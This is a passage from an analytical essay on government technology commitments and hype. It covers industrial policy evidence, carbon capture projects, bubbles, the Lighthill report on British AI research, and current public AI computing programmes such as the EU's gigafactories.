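Hufbauer and Jung (2021), in *Scoring 50 years of US industrial policy, 1970-2020*, graded 18 American policies on whether the industry became competitive, whether the policy saved jobs for no more than the prevailing wage, and whether it advanced the technology. Public research had by far the best record, with DARPA on top. Protection for steel got the lowest grade on all three criteria, a verdict quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from a Half Century of US Industrial Policies* (2021). The Trump administration's first tariffs cost steel users about $900,000 a year for each job saved, compared with an average wage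 of $59,000.

Research programmes scored better than trade protection partly because the grading rewards advancing technology, which is the purpose of research programmes but mostly not of steel tariffs. DARPA has an excellent record, but it also ran Strategic Computing, which was an expensive failure.

### How exactly did governments specify the winner?

Japan's ministry specified the programming approach and the number of processors in advance, and was then stuck with them. American officials defined nanotechnology only by size, so the money could go to whichever chemistry worked. Judging by these two cases, a government does better when it doesn't choose the winning technology in advance.

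The Internet's rules are an exception, because they specify in detail how computers must package and address data. Industry 4.0 is the opposite exception. It was vague enough to include almost any factory equipment, and Italy's machines have so far done little for productivity. The outcome seems to depend on which part the government specifies. The Internet's rules fix how machines connect and leave people free to build what they like at either end, while the Japanese plan fixed the machine's internal design.

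Hufbauer and Jung find that choosing a single firm to advance a technology gives inconsistent results. They contrast this with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme of 2020 that backed several competing COVID-19 vaccines. The programme specified the product but left open how to make it. The IMF's *Industrial Policy* (2025) describes a similar approach in South Korea, where the government at first supported many car makers and let competition decide, until Hyundai came to dominate. Neither example isolates the effect of keeping options open, because the American government had also promised to buy vaccine doses and the Korean firms had to win customers abroad.

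### Patience, and knowing when to stop

Federal agencies paid for computer networks for more than twenty years before most Americans had heard of the Internet. Evidence from larger samples also supports patience. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that the gains from civilian research became clear only 8 to 15 years after funding changed.

Branstetter and Sakakibara found that the patent lead of member firms shrank between about four and eight years after a consortium began, around the time many consortia were ending, and then grew sharply. They suspect that firms were holding back discoveries because patents from the joint work usually belonged to the consortium rather than its members. An evaluation in the seventh year would have found little benefit.

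Japan's government was also patient and kept funding the Fifth Generation project while other approaches to machine intelligence overtook it. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, sees this as common in the United States, where legislators responded to years of failure in ethanol and clean coal with more money. It chose examples that suit its case, but some defenders of industrial policy share its concern.

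Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2023), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, take a broadly favourable view of industrial policy. They argue that a government does not need to pick winners consistently, provided it can stop supporting losers. Stopping support takes clear benchmarks, close monitoring and a way to reverse course. They point out that the US government kept backing Solyndra, a solar panel maker, long after it was clear the company would not become viable.

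An expiry date is one way to make a government reconsider a commitment. Ju, Li and Wei (2026), in *The United States as an Active Industrial Policy Nation*, scanned all 12,167 acts of Congress and 6,030 presidential orders from 1973 to 2022 and found that many industrial policies have one. But an expiry date does not stop the spending by itself. American agencies kept funding nanotechnology after their authorisations lapsed.

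Another reason to doubt that long funding explains success is that officials tend to renew programmes that seem to be working, so a programme's long life may be a result of its success rather than the cause.

### Who was going to pay?

Interactive television fits the idea that a commitment needs a paying user, since no household would have paid anything near what the Orlando service cost. The early Internet does not fit, because for years the government was both the main funder and a main user. Italy's tax credits don't fit either, because companies paid almost two thirds of the price of their machines on average and their productivity still hardly rose. However, buying at a discount shows less confidence in a machine than buying at full price.

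The best evidence on customers comes from projects to capture carbon dioxide from power plants and factories. Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage*, scored 39 American projects on 12 attributes, from capital cost to public opposition. Two people scored each project separately, then discussed and resolved their differences. In two statistical models and the judgements of 14 specialists, the credibility of a project's revenues and of its government incentives ranked among the most important attributes, along with capital cost and the readiness of the technology.

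Worldwide, more than 70 per cent of proposed carbon-capture projects at gas-processing plants are running, while nearly 90 per cent of the capacity proposed for power stations was never built. Gas processors often had a customer, because oil companies buy carbon dioxide and pump it underground to push out more oil. But they also had a mature technology, because the industry had been separating carbon dioxide since the 1970s.

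The 39 projects in the American sample left full documentation and were probably not typical, because developers built 20 of them, a higher share than worldwide.

Users can also value a public service that has no lasting source of funding. Traffic sensors may save drivers time, but the city gets no money from those savings, so nothing replaces the grant when it ends. Nesta's *Busting the hype cycle* describes many smart city products as vulnerable to this problem, and the Indian cities that must now find money for their control rooms face it too.

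### Big projects and small ones

The size of a commitment does not reliably explain how well it aged. Strategic Computing cost more than $1 billion and missed its main goal, while the shared nanotechnology laboratories aged better on only about a tenth of their programme's budget. But the E-rate could spend up to $2.25 billion a year, and schools still depend on it, whereas Columbus had only $50 million and kept little besides a parking app.

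The size of each project probably matters more than the size of the programme. The E-rate's billions paid for thousands of separate purchases, so one school's mistake did not affect the next, whereas Japan's ¥54 billion all depended on one design. The consortia that Branstetter and Sakakibara studied had budgets averaging about ¥9.6 billion in 1990 prices, and larger budgets made little difference to patenting. A consortium with twice the budget had about 2 per cent more patents or 2 to 3 per cent fewer, depending on how the researchers grouped the data.

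Studies of demonstration projects are more negative about large projects. In *Across the "Second Valley of Death"*, Hart (2017) argues that private investors will not fully pay for the first full-scale version of a new energy technology, but that the US government has a poor record of choosing and managing such projects.

Walter Baer studied federal demonstration projects long before he estimated spending on the superhighway. Baer, Johnson and Merrow (1976) examined 24 of them in *Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects* and found that large projects with heavy federal funding were especially prone to difficulty. The successful projects usually used technology that was already well understood, shared costs with local partners, originated outside the federal government, and had no tight deadline.

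Wang, Akimoto and Nemet (2021) studied 263 carbon capture projects from 1995 to 2018 and estimated that each extra million tonnes of annual capacity raised a project's risk of cancellation or indefinite delay by nearly 50 per cent. If a small project had a 10 per cent chance of failing each year, one with a million tonnes more capacity would have a chance of about 15 per cent. At those rates, 59 per cent of the small projects would still be going after five years, compared with 44 per cent of the large ones.

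According to Abdulla and colleagues, quoted in the American Ceramic Society's *Obstacles and opportunities to commercializing carbon capture and storage*, expensive flagship projects rely on government incentives and take years to build, so they can collapse if politicians lose interest in the meantime.

The usual advice is to build up gradually. Nemet, Zipperer and Kraus (2018), in *The valley of death, the technology pork barrel, and public support*, collected 511 demonstration projects in nine fields, including nuclear power, steel and biofuels. They recommend a series of projects of increasing size, so that engineers can learn from each before starting the next. In later slides, Nemet (2023), in *Public support for low-carbon demonstrations*, adds that the projects need income that can withstand changes in market prices. Nemet and colleagues also want sponsors to spread the results widely,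 but Baer and colleagues found that spreading information was not a serious problem. Europe's Lighthouse cities suggest that Baer's team was closer to right, since other cities had access to the results but copied few of the projects.

### Evaluation and luck

Planning an evaluation from the outset seems to have had little influence on which commitments lasted. The nanotechnology initiative began without criteria for judging it as a whole, yet its laboratories aged well. The European Commission's factory initiative, which had no targets for results, is only weak evidence that such planning helps, because nobody knows how well the initiative worked.

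Early planning more clearly affects how much anyone can find out afterwards. Researchers could test the E-rate because California happened to have kept the right records, but nobody can run such a test on Industry 4.0 conferences.

Evaluation may be more effective when funding depends on the results. The IMF describes monthly meetings in South Korea in the 1970s at which senior officials reviewed firms' exports. Firms that missed their targets risked losing state support, even if they were large or well connected. Brazil ran large industrial programmes in the same decade without a comparable system, and economists generally regard Korea's programmes as more successful. The two countries also differed in schooling, land reform, inflation and foreign debt, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the meetings.

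Luck played a part in the five cases. Nobody who funded nanoscale drug carriers in 2001 could have counted on a pandemic in 2020, and the same pandemic kept travellers at home in the last year of Columbus's programme. Luck is a worse explanation for the inference machines, because Japan's planners could have foreseen that general-purpose chips would keep improving.

A government can depend less on luck by funding more projects. If each project has a one in ten chance of success, a programme of forty has a 98.5 per cent chance of at least one success. This assumes that projects fail independently, which forty projects at the Tokyo institute would not have done, because they would all have depended on logic programming. Juhász and colleagues mention Fundación Chile, a development foundation whose four successes, above all in salmon farming, reportedly paid for all its other ventures. They also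 note that the US Energy Department, which lost money on Solyndra, made a similar loan guarantee that helped Tesla avoid failure.

### What five cases cannot separate

Five frames are too few to test seven explanations. Three of the explanations overlap so closely that these cases cannot separate them: the asset was general-purpose, officials left open which technology would win, and they split the money into small purchases. The nanotechnology laboratories and the E-rate have all three features, and the inference machines have none. The overlap is hardly a coincidence, since officials who admit that they don't know which technology will win have good reason to buy things that suit several, and to buy them in many places.

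Programmes with paying users also tend to have long-term funding, because legislators find it harder to end a programme when its users would complain. The nanotechnology laboratories have thousands of users and more than twenty years of funding, and either could have led to the other.

To separate these explanations, researchers need cases in which the features don't occur together, such as a shared scientific instrument that costs a billion dollars, or a cheap prototype with only one use. The carbon capture studies separate some of them. Wang and colleagues' projects all had the same purpose, so a difference between general-purpose and specific assets cannot explain why large plants failed more often. Abdulla and colleagues included cost and revenue in the same models and found that both mattered. Project size and paying customers therefore probably have separate effects, at least for large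 industrial plants. The closest thing to a separate test for general-purpose assets is Branstetter and Sakakibara's finding on basic research, which comes from 53 consortia.

Studies of whole industries are also hard to interpret. If subsidized industries grow more slowly than others, a capable government may be helping industries that market failures hold back, or a captured one may be rewarding struggling firms with good connections. Juhász and colleagues show that the correlation looks the same in both cases. Newer studies examine particular episodes more carefully and tend to find that industrial policy did move activity in the direction governments wanted. That does not show the policy was worth the money, since a government can succeed in expanding steel when the real market failure was in medicines.

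The IMF looked for average effects across 58 countries and 732 narrowly defined industries between 2009 and 2021. Three years after an industry received one more measure of direct support, its output was about 0.5 per cent higher and its productivity about 0.3 per cent higher. These differences are small compared with the sample's normal annual growth of 6.5 per cent in output and about 4 per cent in productivity. The IMF presents them as associations because governments do not choose industries at random.

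The IMF's data also ignore the size of policies, so a grant to one firm can count as much as a national programme. The database behind the count is also incomplete. Using essentially the same definition, Ju and colleagues found roughly four times as many American industrial policies for 2008 to 2022 as it lists. If other countries' records have similar gaps, many industries that the IMF treated as unsupported were receiving help, and the true effect of support could be larger than the IMF estimated.

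## Can a wrong frame still be worth having?

The nanotechnology frame was wrong about the teardrop computer, but the money still bought laboratories that thousands of researchers use. People who defend hype think innovation often works this way. They argue that a government that waits for an accurate story will wait too long, because several groups have to act before anyone can know what a technology is worth, and none wants to go first.

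### Who goes first?

Drivers want to see chargers before they buy an electric car, and charging companies want to see electric cars on the road before they build chargers. Suppose a carmaker and a charging company would each have to invest €10 million. If both invest, each takes in €30 million. If only one does, it takes in nothing. A company that weighs only its expected return will invest if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to invest. Without a shared expectation that both will invest, both may sensibly stay out, although investing would have earned them a combined profit of €40 million.

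A credible announcement that the country is going electric can lift both estimates above a third. The announcement then helps bring about what it predicts, even if it is inaccurate. If each company takes in €15 million, half the forecast, both still make a profit they would have missed by waiting. If each takes in €5 million, both lose money because they believed the forecast. Exaggeration does no harm here as long as the true return stays above the cost, but neither company can check that beforehand.

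Moore's law worked in roughly this way for chip makers, and it helped that the forecast was precise.

A shared story can also attract money for things that have no natural sponsor, such as the microscopes in the nanotechnology laboratories. Agencies had bought such equipment before 2000, so the nanotechnology label probably only got researchers more of it sooner.

### What do booms leave behind?

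Private investors tend to underfund new technology because much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a project costs €100 million and would return €80 million to its investors and €60 million to other firms and customers. Investors who forecast their returns correctly would refuse, although society as a whole would gain €40 million. If excitement leads them to expect €120 million, they go ahead, lose €20 million, and leave everyone else €60 million better off.

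In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez argues that each major wave of technology since the 1770s began with a frenzy in which financiers paid for new infrastructure. A crash followed, and then ordinary firms spent decades putting the infrastructure to use. Bill Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, argues in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that some bubbles are productive, depending on what the speculators bought and who lent them the money. A country keeps its railways even if their shareholders lose their savings, but when banks have lent heavily against overpriced houses, their losses can cut off credit to everyone. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s roughly tripled the length of its network in seven years and ruined many investors, and the fibre glut of the late 1990s followed a similar course.

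Some broader evidence shows that booms bring companies money. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* examines 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, and finds that the parent firm's share price rose and fell rapidly after 73 per cent of them. The firms typically raised new capital during the boom, and raised more when the bubble was bigger, though this doesn't show that they spent it well.

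The boom that paid for the fibre also paid for companies that left much less for others to use. One was eToys, an online toy shop that investors valued at $7.7 billion in February 2000, thirteen months before it closed. That was a third more than the value of Toys "R" Us, which took in as much in one day as eToys had in all of 1999.

The money also had other uses. If the €100 million in the example would otherwise have gone to a project worth €150 million to society, the boom has cost the country €10 million, even though it produced something useful. Later users get an asset cheaply only because its first owners lost money on it. In a private boom, those losses fall mostly on shareholders who chose the risk, but when a government imitates a productive bubble, they fall on taxpayers.

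### When do new technologies produce bubbles?

Most studies of bubbles start from famous ones, so they can't show how technologies that produced bubbles differ from those that didn't. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), began with 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, whether or not investors had speculated on them, and tested their explanation on 30 later innovations. They call a boom and bust a bubble if many inexperienced investors entered the market during it and a recognisable story accompanied it.

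They find that four conditions make a bubble more likely:

- Nobody knows which firms will profit from the technology, or how.
- Investors can buy shares in companies whose fortunes depend on it.
- A simple story, often with a dramatic public event, brings people's beliefs into line.
- Many inexperienced investors have access to the market.

After Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, airlines and aircraft companies made 127 share offerings. The laser and polyester had no comparable event or story and produced no boom. The early telephone's future was very uncertain, but ordinary people could hardly buy shares in it. Goldfarb and Kirsch found that even the smaller shareholders in Bell's company in 1879 held, on average, shares worth about three years of a worker's pay.

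Their best comparison involves one technology in two cities. In April 1879 Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve electric arc lamps. Local business people who knew Brush funded his company and mostly kept their shares. About forty dubious lighting ventures also tried to raise money in the city, with little sign of success. In London, companies with rights to Brush's system sold shares on an exchange that listed small firms and settled accounts every two weeks, so people could buy shares they couldn't afford and sell them before payment was due. British electrical companies registered £9 million of capital in the first five months of 1882, and prices fell sharply in May.

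A broken promise can damage a technology that works. Cleveland got electric lights without a bubble, but London, which had one, stayed mostly without them into the 1890s, after New York and Paris had electric light. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, Parliament reacted to the crash, with encouragement from the gas companies, by passing a law that slowed adoption. Cheap gas probably would have held electricity back in London even without the bubble.

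Pastor and Veronesi show in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* that share prices can rise and fall sharply even if every investor is rational, so a bust doesn't prove that anyone was foolish. While a technology is small and unproven, investors pay for the chance that it will turn out to be huge. Once the whole economy starts to depend on it, its risks affect everyone, and investors will pay less for shares. Pastor and Veronesi find support for this in American railways before the Civil War and in the Internet.

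Neither approach measures whether society benefited overall. Goldfarb and Kirsch also chose innovations that became important, so they left out booms around technologies that never did. Their four conditions are still useful to a finance ministry, because a hype frame often meets the conditions about uncertainty and a simple story, and ministers are seldom experienced investors in the technology. A public programme also has no share price that would fall when the story proves wrong.

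### What did disbelief cost Britain?

It is usually easier to see what a government wasted by believing a frame than what it lost by rejecting one, because the work it would have funded never happened. British research on artificial intelligence in the 1970s is a rare case in which we can make some estimate of the loss.

The Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's university science, had helped set up an AI department at Edinburgh in the 1960s. By the early 1970s the council worried that the field was not delivering what researchers had promised, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Edinburgh was also pressing for an expensive American computer, and its senior staff were quarrelling. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician famous for his work on fluids who had never worked in AI, to review the field. Archival notes in Agar (2020), *What is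 science for?*, show that he charged £12.60 a day for 39 days' work.

The Lighthill report (1973) divided AI into three kinds of work. Lighthill supported automating particular tasks, such as reading printed letters, and using computers to study the brain. He expected the third kind to wither. It was meant to unite the other two and consisted mostly of work on general-purpose robots. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses among ten moves at each step faces a million possible sequences after six steps and ten billion after ten, so a method that succeeds in a toy world can fail in a real one.

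In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), Martin Lam, a former civil servant, judged Lighthill's forecasts more right than wrong. Lighthill had called large spending on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted", and Lam still found no product that could do it. But machine translation had done better than Lighthill expected, and he had underestimated how much specialists' knowledge could reduce a program's search.

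Lighthill forecast only to the end of the century. His view of speech recognition held almost until then, as dictation software for continuous speech went on sale in 1997. Today phones transcribe conversation, and a single AI model can translate, write programs and interpret pictures, which is much closer to the general science he dismissed. A forecast can be right for 25 years and still be a poor reason to end research that takes longer than that to produce results.

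The American researcher John McCarthy put this point to Lighthill in a televised debate in 1973, saying that scientists had studied turbulence in fluids for a century without fully understanding it. By McCarthy's account, Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. Lighthill's colleagues in fluid mechanics carried on and made considerable advances. McCarthy also remarked in his review of the report, *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, that Lighthill named many researchers but none of their papers.

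### Did the report cause the cuts?

Jim Howe, who ran Edinburgh's AI department from 1977 to 1996, describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics that lasted ten years (*Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, 2007). By 1979 the department had only four academic staff, according to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024). The number rose to 15 under the Alvey Programme. An official reviewer estimated that Alvey added 150 to 200 professional staff to academic AI research across the country.

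These are the closest things to a measurement of the report's effect, and they overstate it. Two leading members of the Edinburgh department moved to computer science at the same university in 1979. Donald Michie, who founded AI research there, had a separate unit, and another founder, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had gone to Sussex. A third, Richard Gregory, left in 1970, before the council asked for a review. Nobody seems to have published a count of British AI researchers in 1972 to compare with the later counts.

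The effects on individuals are also hard to separate from ordinary career moves. Geoffrey Hinton finished a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1977, soon moved to California, and spent most of his career in North America, where he did the work on neural networks that later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. Better British funding might have kept him in Britain. But during the lean years, Edinburgh's small department also developed Edinburgh Prolog, a version of the logic language that strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. That project later frightened the British government into funding AI again.

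Some historians doubt that Lighthill's report had that much influence. Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar likewise found that the council had steered the apparently independent review at the start. If so, some of the cuts would have happened without the report.

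Haigh also questions the idea of a worldwide collapse. The AI group of the main American computing society had 1,241 members when the report came out and 3,500 by mid-1978, growing far faster than the society as a whole. American laboratories did lose some military money, but Congress had told the defence research agency in 1973 to fund only work with a direct military use. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Alan Bundy, who joined Edinburgh in 1971, blames Lighthill's report for drastic cuts across the world. Haigh's evidence is stronger on this point, though membership of an American society is weak evidence about posts in Britain, where Bundy and Howe saw the cuts themselves.

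Lam gives a convincing explanation of how one report could have so much influence. He sat on a government research board and a jury in the same period, and noticed that on both, members with no view of their own were grateful for anyone who had a firm one. He thought most of the people Lighthill influenced had never read the report. They knew only that it was against AI, although Lighthill had backed two of the field's three kinds of work.

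Lighthill claimed in 1982 that the report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because it let the university move Michie to the sidelines. He had every reason to think so. Lam rules out the idea that the report made its own forecasts come true, since so much AI research went on elsewhere. That is a good defence of Lighthill's forecasts but a weaker one of British policy, because even if the technology advanced without Britain, the country would still have lost the people who understood it.

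The reversal was quick. In October 1982 Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a paper for the council that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lam attributes the change mainly to the Japanese announcement, although expert systems had also begun to work by then. By 1990 Needham suspected that the reversal had gone too far, and asked what else the researchers might have been doing. Keeping a few more posts through the 1970s would have cost a tiny fraction of the £200 million the government later put into Alvey, and would have given ministers more people to ask about Japan's plan.

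### One approach or many?

A wrong frame is most likely to be worth having when it raises effort across many approaches, and most dangerous when it concentrates effort on one. Suppose there are ten ways to build a new kind of machine, only one will work, and nobody knows which. If a government splits €100 million equally among them, the right one is certain to get €10 million. If it puts everything into one, it has a 10 per cent chance of funding the right one.

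Spreading the money works only if €10 million is enough to learn something. If no approach can succeed with less than €50 million, ten small grants are sure to fail, while two large ones have a 20 per cent chance of producing a success. Early research usually needs only small teams, so a broad frame suits it. A factory or a large prototype may need a narrower frame that concentrates the money, preferably after cheaper work has reduced the options.

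An official can tell the two kinds of frame apart by asking how much of the budget would still be useful if the favourite approach failed. Most of the nanotechnology budget would have been, but almost none of the money spent on the machines in Tokyo.

The question also applies to scepticism. Lighthill's rejection of one kind of research might have been a reasonable bet, but committees applied his doubts to the whole field. This could do so much damage because British AI researchers had few other places to apply if the Science Research Council turned them down, whereas American nanotechnology researchers could try another agency if one lost interest.

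## Which frames steer public spending on AI now?

Governments described AI in similar terms even before chatbots made it famous. *Talking AI into Being* (2022), by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and as something that would transform society, though each imagined a different future. Bareis and Katzenbach call the strategies a hybrid of policy and rhetoric because each document both describes a future and directs money towards it. Spending has since grown, and governments now frame AI in several ways that favour different purchases.

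### Four stories about AI

The main frame in Washington is a race with China. The Trump administration called its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race* and argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. In 2017, China's government had encouraged fears of losing this race by publishing a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American AI companies often repeat the race story and benefit from it, because it makes any rule that slows them seem to help China.

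European leaders talk more about technological sovereignty, meaning control over the technology their economies depend on. In September 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called a European AI "essential for our future independence". European officials worry that foreign suppliers could use Europe's dependence on them as a weapon, according to the Associated Press's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

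The claim that human-level AI will arrive soon comes mostly from the heads of the companies building it, but it has also appeared in budget speeches. In May 2025 von der Leyen told a conference that when officials negotiated the current EU budget, they expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that they now expected this in 2026. When a civil liberties group asked for the evidence, the Commission cited statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. Dozens of scientists then asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) objects more generally that researchers disagree about what artificial general intelligence is, so a shared wish to build it can hide the lack of a shared goal. Supporters of nanotechnology had the same difficulty because they disagreed about what "nano" meant.

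Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to spread over decades, because companies, professions and laws change slowly however fast the models improve. China's government also focuses on adoption but wants it sooner. In August 2025 it set a target of more than 70 per cent use of AI devices and software agents by 2027.

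People within one country can hold all of these views. *Negotiating AI(s) futures* (Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng, 2025) studies competing views of AI among stakeholders in the United States, China and Germany. A national strategy therefore reflects the views of the group that persuaded the government. A finance ministry that believes in an AI race will pay for faster development, and one that believes in sovereignty will pay for domestic suppliers. A government that expects human-level AI soon is more likely to buy computing power early, while one that expects slower change is more likely to fund training and help for ordinary firms.

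### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's largest AI project, a plan to build several AI gigafactories, combines the first three stories. An AI gigafactory is a very large data centre for training and running AI models, with at least three times the AI computing power of JUPITER, Europe's most powerful AI supercomputer. The European Commission dates the project to February 2025, when von der Leyen announced that the EU would mobilise €20 billion for it.

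In the call for bids that followed on 30 July 2026, the Commission offered €10 billion of public money for up to seven sites and hoped for another €20 billion from private investors. Sedlák writes in *Sliby vs. realita* that the Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion and ended up with half. But the original plan to "mobilise" €20 billion could include private money, in which case the total has grown to €30 billion.

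Much less money, about €1 billion, is committed, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The *Tender Specifications* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the joint European supercomputing body that runs the bidding, break down the EU's share and measure computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites | Total from the EU |
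|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at the start, per site | 25,000 H100 equivalents | 40,000 H100 equivalents | |
| EU money at the start, per site | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Minimum size after expansion, per site | 75,000 H100 equivalents | 100,000 H100 equivalents | |
| Further EU money, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | Up to €4 billion, if the next EU budget provides it |

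National governments must at least match EU funding. So about €2 billion of the €10 billion is for the opening phase, and the other €8 billion depends on a budget that EU governments have not yet agreed. The opening phase is also smaller than publicised. A medium site could start at about the size of JUPITER, which has roughly 24,000 H100 equivalents. It could contain far fewer chips than that, since a newer chip counts as several H100s.

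A winning consortium, not the public authorities, will build, own and pay for the site. It has up to 18 months to get the site running and must pass a technical audit before public buyers start paying. They then pay over five years for a share of the computing time, at prices fixed in advance. The EU's payments cannot exceed 17 per cent of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, so a consortium would have to spend nearly €5.9 billion on equipment to collect the full €1 billion. If national governments contribute the same amount, the public covers about a third of the equipment, and the owners pay for the rest, the building and its electricity.

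This arrangement protects taxpayers better than most of the earlier programmes did. If nobody builds a site, the public pays nothing. If a consortium builds one and customers don't come, the owners bear the first losses, though the public would still owe five years of payments for computing time.

### Who will use them?

Critics doubt that Europe has enough customers for the gigafactories. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from a European think tank, points out that the public purchase fills only part of each site. The rest needs commercial customers, and the companies with enough demand are likely to include the American cloud giants whose dominance in Europe the project is meant to reduce. The rules let such companies rent large blocks of capacity as "anchor customers" and exempt the services they sell from the sovereignty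 conditions. Open Future also argues that the EU is betting that European companies and researchers will need very large central sites.

In a joint letter with an AI academy in March, the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC for a firmer rule that would reject any consortium in which a non-European cloud provider held a dominant position. The final rules partly meet this request. They require European owners to control the company that leads each consortium, and they let a public body block worrying foreign customers, including those of the anchor tenants. But the site can still earn most of its income from an American tenant.

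The Commission replies that Europe has too little computing power to develop or run advanced AI, and that this shortage holds back its whole economy. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, called access to computing at this scale "a strategic necessity". The Commission also cites 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, which it received after an informal call in 2025. These proposals are weak evidence of demand, because they came from groups that wanted to build sites with public help, and expressing interest takes little effort.

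Signed contracts would be better evidence, and the rules ask bidders for letters of intent and advance contracts from customers. Sedlák reports that České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company preparing a bid, has agreements with a Spanish and a German firm that together want tens of megawatts of capacity, while a medium site needs at least 120 megawatts after its expansion.

### What has happened to the bids

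The original deadline for AI gigafactory bids was 12 November 2026. In October EuroHPC moved it to 3 December, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived. The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, because consortia usually submit large bids in the last days before a deadline, and three weeks remained.

The later delays are more informative about the public money. On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that national governments could finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders had to resubmit anything they had already entered in the system. At the end of November the deadline for large sites moved to 30 December to give bidders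 more time, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports. Officials still expect to choose winners in early 2027 and construction to start that year.

A manager at the Czech company told Sedlák that another unexpected delay did not look very professional. The remaining bidders include a Spanish group made up of the national government, Catalonia, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the software firm Multiverse Computing.

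The sovereignty frame has been giving way to practical needs. In October the call for AI gigafactories was open to companies from the United States, Britain, Japan and India, which *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (Economía Digital, 2026) presents as a way to attract capital. In November, *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026) reported that tougher performance rules were pushing bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, to secure the hardware. It encourages but does not require bidders to add European chips in the expansion phase.

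### An American, an Indian and a British commitment

Other governments are buying computing power in different ways. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The order told the Energy Department to join the supercomputers and data of its national laboratories into one platform for AI research. It provided no money, so the department has to pay from what Congress gives it. Much of the equipment already existed, so some of the mission is probably existing work under a new name. The mission is also a fairly safe purchase, because physicists and chemists would use those computers even without it.

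India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years, some 44 per cent of it for computing. Officials planned for 10,000 chips and had more than 38,000 available by late 2025. Private companies own the chips, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the hourly price for approved users, mainly start-ups and researchers. Users pay the rest, so the government can see whether they want the service. It learned much less about demand from the lists of completed projects in its smart cities. The mission also makes a more specific bet by supporting companies that train models in Indian languages.

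Britain mostly buys machines for researchers. Isambard-AI in Bristol cost £225 million and opened in July 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. The government has also promised £1 billion to increase its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. But British policy has been unsteady. In August 2024 a new government dropped an £800 million supercomputer planned for Edinburgh, and ten months later it promised £750 million for one in the same city.

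Under the Indian and European schemes, the chips' owners bear the risk that the chips lose value, while in Britain the government bears it. But British researchers get a shared facility without commercial tenants, much like the nanotechnology laboratories, which remained useful. The American mission depends least on any prediction about AI coming true, but the order funded far less than it promised.

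### How far does AI resemble the earlier cases?

The largest difference is that researchers can measure how quickly AI improves. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched its hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The planners of the Fifth Generation and the promoters of nanotechnology had no comparable evidence for their largest promises.

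More than a billion people already use AI, and most of them started without a subsidy, whereas Italy used tax credits to help companies buy networked machines.

Most of the money going into AI is private. Nvidia's revenue for a single quarter was $115.8 billion, about 93 per cent of it from data centres (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, November 2026). Its data-centre sales came to nearly $1.2 billion a day, so the EU's firm €1 billion for gigafactories equals roughly one day of them. The superhighway is the closest of the five cases in this respect, since private companies far outspent the government there too. Governments in that position have little influence over how fast the technology develops, but they can affect where companies build, who gets access and what the rules are.

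In other respects, AI is a typical hype frame. It involves rivalry between countries, and governments cite one another's programmes as evidence of urgency, much as they did after Japan's announcement in 1981. The term "AI" is also broad enough to cover chatbots, software that spots tumours on scans and route planning for delivery vans, which makes it easy to relabel existing work as AI.

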